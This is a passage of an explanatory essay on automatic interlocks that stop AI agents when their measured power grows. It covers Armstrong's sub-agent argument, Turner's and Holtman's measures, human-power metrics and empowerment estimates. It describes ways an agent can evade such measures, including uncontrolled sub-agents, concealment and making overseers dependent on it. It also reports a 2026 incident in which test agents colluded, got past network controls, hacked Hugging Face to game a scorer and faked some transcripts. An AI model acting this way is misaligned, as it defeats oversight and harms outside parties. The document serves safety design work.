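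Armstrong collected the argument in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, which includes a case that shows what the agent has to give up. The auxiliary goal gives one point the first time any robot reaches a red button. The agent is eight turns away from it, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its attainable utility is 0.43. It incurs a penalty if it gets any closer. A short corridor to the blue button passes the red one and takes nine turns, while a safe detour takes 28. The agent stays where it is and sends a sub-agent down the short corridor. When the sub-agent is one step from the red button, its attainable utility is 0.9, but the agent's own is still 0.43.

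That holds only while the main agent can't command the sub-agent. If it could shout "go south!" and the sub-agent would obey, the main agent's own attainable utility would be 0.9 too. So only sub-agents that don't take orders from the main agent escape this measure, and stopping the main agent wouldn't stop them.

An agent can also evade the measure without a sub-agent. If it makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can walk straight past the red button without becoming any more able to press it. Armstrong argues more generally that the measure depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower the reading by restricting its own future actions. His argument mostly doesn't apply to measures that count only losses of ability, since a sub-agent doesn't let the agent become weaker than those measures allow. But such measures don't help an interlock, which has to detect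 gains in ability.

Similar reasoning seems to apply to POWER and empowerment. Both depend on what an agent could still choose to bring about, and a sub-agent that ignores the agent adds nothing to those choices.

### Turner's replies

Turner welcomed the argument. He thought the main open problem in the field was that an agent could make the formal measure stop tracking its real power. But he expected a better design to solve this, as better designs had resolved earlier objections.

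He proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and measuring changes in how well the agent could achieve its own goal. He reasoned that an agent gains power in order to do better at that goal, and that it can't become better at it without raising the measure, because the measure is how well it can achieve the goal. He also stopped counting decreases and the reward from the current step, so that the agent could collect reward without a penalty.

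Armstrong replied that the measure still compares acting with doing nothing. Once the sub-agent exists, the main agent can do nothing forever, and the difference is zero again. Building the sub-agent can escape the measure too. The agent programs the sub-agent to hold it back for one turn if the work finishes on time, but not if it finishes a turn late. Pausing for a turn then loses the agent nothing, so building is never measurably better than doing nothing. Turner basically agreed with this diagnosis. He later said he thought it somewhat more likely than not that there was no clean solution, though he hadn't thought very hard about one.

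Turner's revised measure is close to Holtman's, but Turner's compares an action with doing nothing, while Holtman's U_p is a total. When a sub-agent is making 60 clips a step, the main agent's action and inaction may be worth the same, but each is worth 600 points, so the interlock reads 600.

### Power that no goal or count includes

Victoria Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure of side effects probably couldn't be both useful and independent of what people want. A measure of power has slightly better prospects of being both, because money and computers help with so many goals. But it would include some forms of power only if somebody had thought of them beforehand.

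Suppose the factory agent, at its managers' request, does small favours for local officials, heats the town with waste steam and sorts through years of company correspondence. Its bank balance and server count don't change. The favours affect U_p only if the agent's world model predicts that the officials will return them in a way that produces more paperclips. They affect an auxiliary goal only if the officials could deliver it.

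The heating makes people reluctant to press the stop button in winter. This gives the agent real power over its overseers, but it doesn't raise U_p, because pressing the button doesn't stop the agent in Holtman's planning world. The design that removes the agent's incentive to gain this kind of power therefore also keeps U_p from measuring it.

The agent may learn from the letters which officials are in debt and which competitors have weak security. This knowledge is useless while the best plan is to tune machines. If the owners then give the agent a new reward function for winning a planning dispute, the knowledge could immediately become very useful. Before changing the reward function, the owners could check for such knowledge by having the planner work out, without acting, how well it would do at several goals it has never had. This test would reveal only knowledge useful for the goals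 they try.

### What the world model gets wrong

A forecast of power can't include anything the agent's world model leaves out. Holtman expects a realistic agent to have only *partial observation*, meaning it receives limited and perhaps noisy sensor readings instead of the full state of the world. Its learning system stores its inferences in whatever form its designers find convenient, and people may be unable to interpret most of them.

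Holtman requires only that engineers can always extract from the agent's model a list of projected sensor readings that match what the real sensors will show. This is a case of *symbol grounding*, meaning that a quantity in the model keeps referring to the right thing in the world. These readings are enough for U_p even if the rest of the model is almost a black box. But an auxiliary goal such as "have many people follow your instructions" would need a sensor that counts those people. Without one, the designers couldn't find the number in the model, even if the agent's predictions depended on it.

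Grounding doesn't guarantee a good long-range forecast. Holtman's suggested criterion compares projected and real readings at the current and next steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a steady reward, 99% of U_p comes from later steps, which this comparison doesn't test directly.

A good record of past predictions doesn't guarantee that the measure will capture an agent's power either. Holtman points out that a giant table listing what followed every state the agent has been in would fit all past observations perfectly. The table would contain nothing about takeovers, because the agent has never attempted one.

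Readable models, such as Holtman's list of physical objects and their positions, can also be wrong. He suggests a function that searches the list for anything near the agent's computer that shouldn't be there. Some sensor inputs might lead the learning system to put many objects in the wrong places, and the search would then miss an intruder. An interlock that searched the same list for extra machines could miss them for the same reason.

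For U_p, some of these errors are harmless, because the agent chooses its plans with the same faulty model. In the small factory, success in coercing people was worth 590 points. Suppose the agent's threats have an 80% chance of working. If the agent puts the chance at 10%, U_p is too low, but the agent also sticks to honest work. But if it puts the chance at 20%, it values coercion at 118 and ordinary production at 100, so it chooses coercion while U_p stays far below the limit of 300. With an accurate model, U_p would have been 472, and the interlock would have stopped the agent before it made a threat.

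### Concealment and blind spots

An agent conceals its power when it chooses a plan because of the plan's effect on the reading. Turner gave an example in which the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. The agent builds a machine that watches its behaviour and, if it ever starts pursuing that goal, limits it to the chance of survival it had at the beginning. Its measured ability to survive then never rises, however powerful it becomes. An agent that loses points for a high reading and searches widely enough for plans can do this without any notion of deception.

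Holtman's planner has nothing to gain from a low reading, but it can still choose a plan that gives it power the measure misses if that plan scores well for another reason. For example, it might rent computing time through a contractor who charges less than the usual cloud provider. The server count would stay at ten while the planner's computing power doubled.

The two cases need different repairs. If the owners find out about the contractor, they can add contractors to the count, and the planner has no reason to look for another gap. But an agent that loses points for a high reading does have a reason, so it will look for another gap after each repair.

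### Measuring the whole system, or measuring it several ways

Armstrong considered the obvious answer to his sub-agent argument, adding the sub-agent's abilities to the main agent's, but found that this requires a definition of a sub-agent, which is very hard to give. The agent's helper might be something with no choices to measure, such as a boulder that the agent has set rolling towards the blue button. A boulder can't swerve to the red button because of its momentum, and a robot with fixed instructions can't because of its programming. It is hard to say why the robot's unused abilities should count when the boulder's don't.

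A measure can avoid having to distinguish an agent from its sub-agents by ignoring who does what. An older scheme, *twenty billion questions*, penalises changes in a long list of variables, whoever causes them, and Armstrong found that sub-agents don't neutralise it. But it measures effects instead of abilities, so a sub-agent that had gathered an army without using it might leave most of the variables unchanged.

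U_p also covers the whole system, though only for the agent's own goal, so it makes sense to combine it with another measure. How much this helps depends on whether the measures fail independently. Suppose two measures each miss one dangerous plan in ten. If their errors are independent, only one dangerous plan in a hundred gets past both, but if their errors always coincide, one in ten still does. U_p, POWER and attainable utility can all rely on the same world model, so one mistake in it about how people respond to threats could lower all three readings. Bank records don't depend on that model, so they complement U_p better than another forecast would.

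### Measuring the power people keep

One commenter on Armstrong's post thought the loophole existed because the measure doesn't distinguish sub-agents from people. An interlock could make that distinction by measuring how much people can still do. Designers would then need to identify the people, which is much easier than identifying every sub-agent, and it wouldn't matter which machine was restricting them.

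*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives a detailed measure of this kind. Roughly, the measure reflects how many different goals a person could reach and how reliably. Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to pursue human power as its goal, and they don't propose an interlock.

A goal here is a set of states that someone might want to bring about, such as the factory being closed on a given date. The AI system doesn't guess which goals people actually have. For each possible goal, it estimates V, the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. The estimate allows for habits, mistakes and limited information, and for what other people and the AI system would do. The person's power, in bits, is:

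W = log₂(V₁² + V₂² + V₃² + …)

Squaring gives extra weight to reliable options. (The general formula allows any power above 1.) Suppose a factory manager cares about eight possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen:

| What the manager can do | Sum of the squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bring about any of the eight for certain | 8 | 3 bits |
| Give any one of them a 50% chance | 2 | 1 bit |
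| Nothing, so each has a one in eight chance | 1/8 | −3 bits |

To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham take 1 divided by each person's sum of squares, add up the results, raise the total to a power above 1 and make the result negative. Two people with 2 bits each have a total of 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the total is 1/16 + 1, or about 1.06, which gives a much lower score, although the bits add up to four in both cases. The score therefore rises little when the AI system makes powerful people more powerful, but falls a lot when it takes away somebody's last options. The system maximises the discounted sum of these scores over time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds up its objective in a similar order, from one person's ability to reach one goal to everybody's power over the whole future.

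An interlock could stop the agent when projected human power falls below a floor. Suppose the agent in the manager example plans to create a sub-agent that would ignore the manager's instructions half the time. Her projected power drops from 3 bits to 1 as soon as the model predicts this, whether or not the sub-agent obeys the main agent. The calculation would need an accurate model of the world, including a working stop button. It shouldn't use Holtman's planning world, because people there can't stop the agent.

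The combined score isn't sensitive enough for an interlock. With a thousand people at 3 bits each, the total before the last steps of the formula is 125. If the agent reduces one person to zero bits, the total rises to only 125.9. A separate minimum for each person would catch this, but it would also produce more false alarms, since people lose options for other reasons, such as illness or a failed business.

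Promises can distort the reading too. Heitzig and Potham model people as expecting the worst action that the AI system hasn't ruled out, to give the system a reason to make commitments, such as responding to certain spoken commands in certain ways. In their model, a commitment permanently removes options from the system. A real agent might break its promise, and the reading would be too high until it did.

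Dependence on the agent causes the most trouble. Suppose people in the town heated by the factory have 3.5 bits of power each while the agent runs, but would have only 1 bit each if it stopped, because their old boilers are gone. An interlock with a floor of 2 bits doesn't trip. Comparing people's power with what they would have if the agent stopped counts 2.5 bits per person in the agent's favor, so the agent looks better the more the town depends on it. If something else later pushes people below the floor, the interlock stops the agent and leaves them worse off.

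A better measure is probably the power people would have if the agent stopped now. This figure falls as each boiler disappears, so a floor of 2.5 bits could stop the agent while most homes can still do without it. The measure also covers the sub-agent that keeps running after the main agent stops, because the calculation switches off only the main agent. If the model predicts that the sub-agent will ignore the manager, her forecast power will be low even before anyone builds the sub-agent.

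## Could today's AI agents be fitted with such an interlock?

Most AI agents in 2026 consist of a language model and an ordinary program around it, often called a *harness*. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes the next action, such as opening a web page or running a command. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record, and calls the model again. An interlock can easily halt this loop, because the model can't act once the harness stops carrying out its commands, but finding something for the interlock to measure is much harder.

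Holtman's rule uses U_p, which is calculated from a reward function and a planning world. Developers reward a model during training, for example with a point whenever its code passes a test, but the finished model usually runs without any function that scores outcomes, and it has no separate planning world. If it plans, it does so partly in the text it writes before acting, its *chain of thought*, and partly inside a network of billions of numbers, where nobody knows how to find and read a forecast. This also rules out Holtman's way of keeping an agent indifferent to its interlocks, because engineers have no hand-written structure from which to omit the interlocks, and the model's training text contains plenty about off switches.

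### Agents that estimate their future reward

Some agents produce a number like U_p. MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance, builds a model that predicts rewards and searches it for good moves. The search also estimates the reward still to come. Dreamer, which learns from images, practises inside its own world model and trains a network to make the same kind of estimate. Engineers could compare either estimate with a limit before every action. Holtman thought his designs would fit agents with a learned model naturally, and that adding the interlocks to agents without one would be "very straightforward", but he didn't back this up with an experiment.

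Engineers who fitted an agent with this interlock would have to prevent it from learning about the interlock from stopped training runs. Dreamer's model predicts whether a run is about to end, so they would need to treat a stopped run as an incomplete recording rather than as one that ended.

A game in which an agent can gather resources and use them to harm other players would test the interlock better than a board game would. Researchers would count how many harmful plans the interlock stopped before the first step, and how many harmless ones it stopped by mistake. In chess, MuZero's estimate goes from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a limit of 0.9 would stop it whenever it rated a win as nearly certain.

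Some methods for training language models use a second network to predict how much reward the model will earn. Developers could keep that network after training and connect it to an interlock, but it would predict reward on training tasks. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, an agent that is 95% likely to pass honestly already has a reading of 0.95, so gaining power could raise the reading by at most 0.05.

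Holtman mentions, as a last resort, rewarding a learner for doing exactly what the SI rules prescribe. This works in theory for any learner, but he warned that it could take impractically long. Somebody would also have to work out what the rules prescribe in each situation, which for a language-model agent requires the missing U_p.

### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

Empowerment needs no reward function, so it is a natural substitute. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a way to estimate it from records of what agents did. The original measure considers how much an agent could influence if it chose its actions for that purpose. Song and colleagues measure how much influence its actual choices have:

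score of an action = average of log₂ [P(later state | present state, action) / P(later state | present state)]

The later state is a random number of steps ahead. Suppose an agent on a login page types the right password half the time, and only the right password lets it in. Knowing that it typed the right one raises its chance of getting in from 50% to 100%, so the action scores 1 bit.

Two descriptions of the same situation rarely match word for word, so counting states is impractical. Song and colleagues instead trained a network to pick out the page an agent later reached from among pages from other runs. The network did this once knowing only the current page, and once knowing the action too. The difference between the two scores shows how much the action helped predict the later page. The researchers checked the method on two small text games, moving around a 5-by-5 grid and the Tower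 of Hanoi, where they could also calculate the answer directly. The estimates and the direct calculations had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

They then tested four language models on imitation websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher empowerment also tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The correlation across all four sites combined was only 0.39. The same empowerment reading can therefore correspond to different levels of reward on different sites, and an interlock might need a separate limit for each.

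In the experiment most relevant to an interlock, the researchers removed the automatic login from a shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details scored an average of 0.268 bits, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure includes some estimation error. The difference was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames, where the agent made few invalid attempts.

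Logging in increases the agent's power, and the method detected this although nobody had labelled logins as important. But these figures are averages, and an interlock has to judge each action individually. The agent also needed to log in to do its job, so an interlock that tripped at login would have halted legitimate work.

The definition itself causes a worse problem. If the agent types the right password 99% of the time, knowing its action hardly changes the forecast, so the same action scores only about 0.01 bits. An agent that pursues power more single-mindedly therefore gets a lower reading. Comparing its action with what a mixed group of agents would do in the same situation might fix this.

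The method also can score an action only after it has been carried out, because it compares each action with what the agent saw later. Engineers could train another network to predict the score before the harness carries out the action. But that network would learn only from the kinds of action in its records, which probably wouldn't include a takeover.

Some of the measure's errors matter less for an interlock than for Song and colleagues, who wanted to measure general ability. Qwen2.5-32B did badly on an imitation of Reddit but had a fairly high reading because, in 43 of 106 runs, it left the test environment for external addresses, mostly the real Reddit. The reading was a misleading sign of ability, but an alarm based on it would have been correct. In the retail part of a customer-service test, however, the weaker models had higher readings because they invented many faulty commands and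 got many different error messages back, so an interlock would have stopped the agents that were achieving least.

It might be simpler to ask another language model how much power the agent has. Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition of empowerment and statistics about each situation, and its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high. This may be partly because they asked it for a score from 0 to 10 instead of a number of bits. An interlock could still work with estimates on the wrong scale, as long as the model ranked situations correctly.

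### Money, computers and copies

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a benchmark, *RepliBench*, that tests whether models could copy themselves. Its 86 tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), copying the model onto new computers, and keeping it running there for long periods. The five models in the first tests could set up rented computers and extract weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that lasted. *RepliBench* concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

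According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the third quarter of 2025 the five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but still struggled to copy themselves onto computers and stay there. AISI ran these tests in controlled, simplified environments. The results are about a year old, so they probably understate what current models can do.

This order of progress suits an interlock that counts an agent's holdings, since money and rented computers are easier to count than hidden copies of the agent. The benchmark scores couldn't replace these counts, because test scores don't measure what an agent has access to.

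Owners can already cap a deployed agent's spending, give it only certain passwords and tools, and restrict how long it runs or how much text it generates. These limits apply to what the agent has now or has already used, not to the power it is predicted to have.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

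Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents still tried to get a passing mark. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

A limit on each agent's expected score would probably have missed this. An agent could earn at most a pass on its own task, so one about to join the attack may well have expected a lower score than an agent with an easy task. A separate limit for each task might have worked better. An honest agent should expect a score close to zero on a task that no model has solved, so a jump to 0.3 would be suspicious. But the test was meant to discover when a model could solve such a task, and this limit would also stop the first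 model to do so honestly.

Engineers would also have needed to know what the agents thought the scorer rewarded. Within hours, the agents had worked out answers that, as METR understands it, would have passed. The agents didn't rely on these answers because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. A forecast based on the real scorer would have predicted nearly full marks long before the attack, with nothing left to gain from attacking.

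A limit on each agent's access would have caught only some of the agents. They could use the message board with the ordinary permissions they needed to install software, so joining it didn't change their official access. But a few gained much more access. Some reached the public internet, and one found login details for 14 Hugging Face users and shared them with the other agents. To catch these agents, the limit would have had to count access that OpenAI never granted, which wouldn't appear in a list of granted permissions.

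A constraint blocks an action but, unlike an interlock, leaves the agent running. On July 9, for example, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent kept working and later got around them. An interlock that tripped on the first blocked attempt would have halted that agent, although the other agents would have continued. It might also halt many harmless agents, since ordinary software often attempts connections that a network doesn't allow.

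METR found that together the agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, often because some risked failing their tasks to find something out for the others. A limit for the whole group would have had to be based on what the agents could do by pooling their access, knowledge and effort. Adding up the agents' separate readings would give too low a figure, because a password held by one agent and a discovery made by another may be useful only together.

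A much simpler group measure is the number of agents in contact with one another, which should have been zero. Within a few hours of the first message on July 8, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages. An interlock set to a limit of ten would have tripped about two days before the attack began on July 11. But it would have had to monitor everything the agents shared, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

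The interlock would also have had to stop the whole group of agents. One agent coordinated much of the work, giving out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In 9 of 30 runs METR picked at random, the agent doing the run had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator. But the coordinator had taken over from an earlier agent, so another might have replaced it if the interlock had shut it down. An empowerment estimate like Song and colleagues' wouldn't have captured the coordinator's influence, because it leaves out indirect influence on what other agents believe and decide.

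An interlock that relied on the agents' transcripts could have received false readings. METR found successful small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI said none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs its graders and monitors see. Even if those logs are sound, it would be safer to check them against network records that the agents can't change.

A fixed budget would have helped as well. OpenAI found that the longer it let the models work, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board. It had given some agents a far larger reasoning budget than its customers can buy, to measure the most the models could do.

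### Who decides to stop

Developers typically look for dangerous abilities with tests like the one the agents were taking. Their safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, contain if-then commitments, under which people decide what safeguards a model needs when its test results cross a threshold. OpenAI runs its hacking test without the filters it uses for customers, so the results show the model's full ability.

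These thresholds apply to a whole model, and people usually have time to discuss the results. An interlock applies to one running agent or group of agents and triggers without human approval. The two could work together, since the framework could be used to decide which models must have an interlock. But safeguards chosen after a test can't protect anyone during it, and in July 2026 the danger came from the test itself.

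OpenAI's account shows how people decided whether to intervene:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of an internal software server | Received an alert; the staff on call advised that stopping the test wasn't required |
| July 4–6 | Used the server so heavily that it went down | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses it had found |
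| July 7–8 | Set up a new message board and reached the internet | Resumed the tests |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't yet know |
| July 19–20 | (The attack was over) | Noticed suspicious activity, linked it to Hugging Face and began containment |

OpenAI said that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also said that on July 5 and 6, the leaders in charge of incidents didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was.

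OpenAI offers customers something closer to an automatic stop. Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex, has a second model check any command that needs special permission before the harness runs it. The feature can then block the command or ask the user. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on records of the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Auto-review is a constraint, because the agent can carry on after a refusal, but engineers could easily make the harness halt the agent instead. They would first have to measure how often it flags ordinary work, which they can't do from records of an attack.

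Auto-review also judges one command at a time. OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses, passwords and permissions into an attack that people may not foresee if they assess each one separately. Ideally, a measure of predicted power would account for such combinations, but nobody has a reliable measure for language-model agents.

In this case, a cruder trigger might have been enough. On June 27, an ordinary security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. If OpenAI had connected that tool to an off switch, the test would have stopped that day. OpenAI would have lost some computing time, and false alarms might have stopped its work in other weeks. The agents already had administrator access on June 27, which could have been detected. Even a good forecast of their plans that day might not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face, because it grew out of projects they started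 in July.
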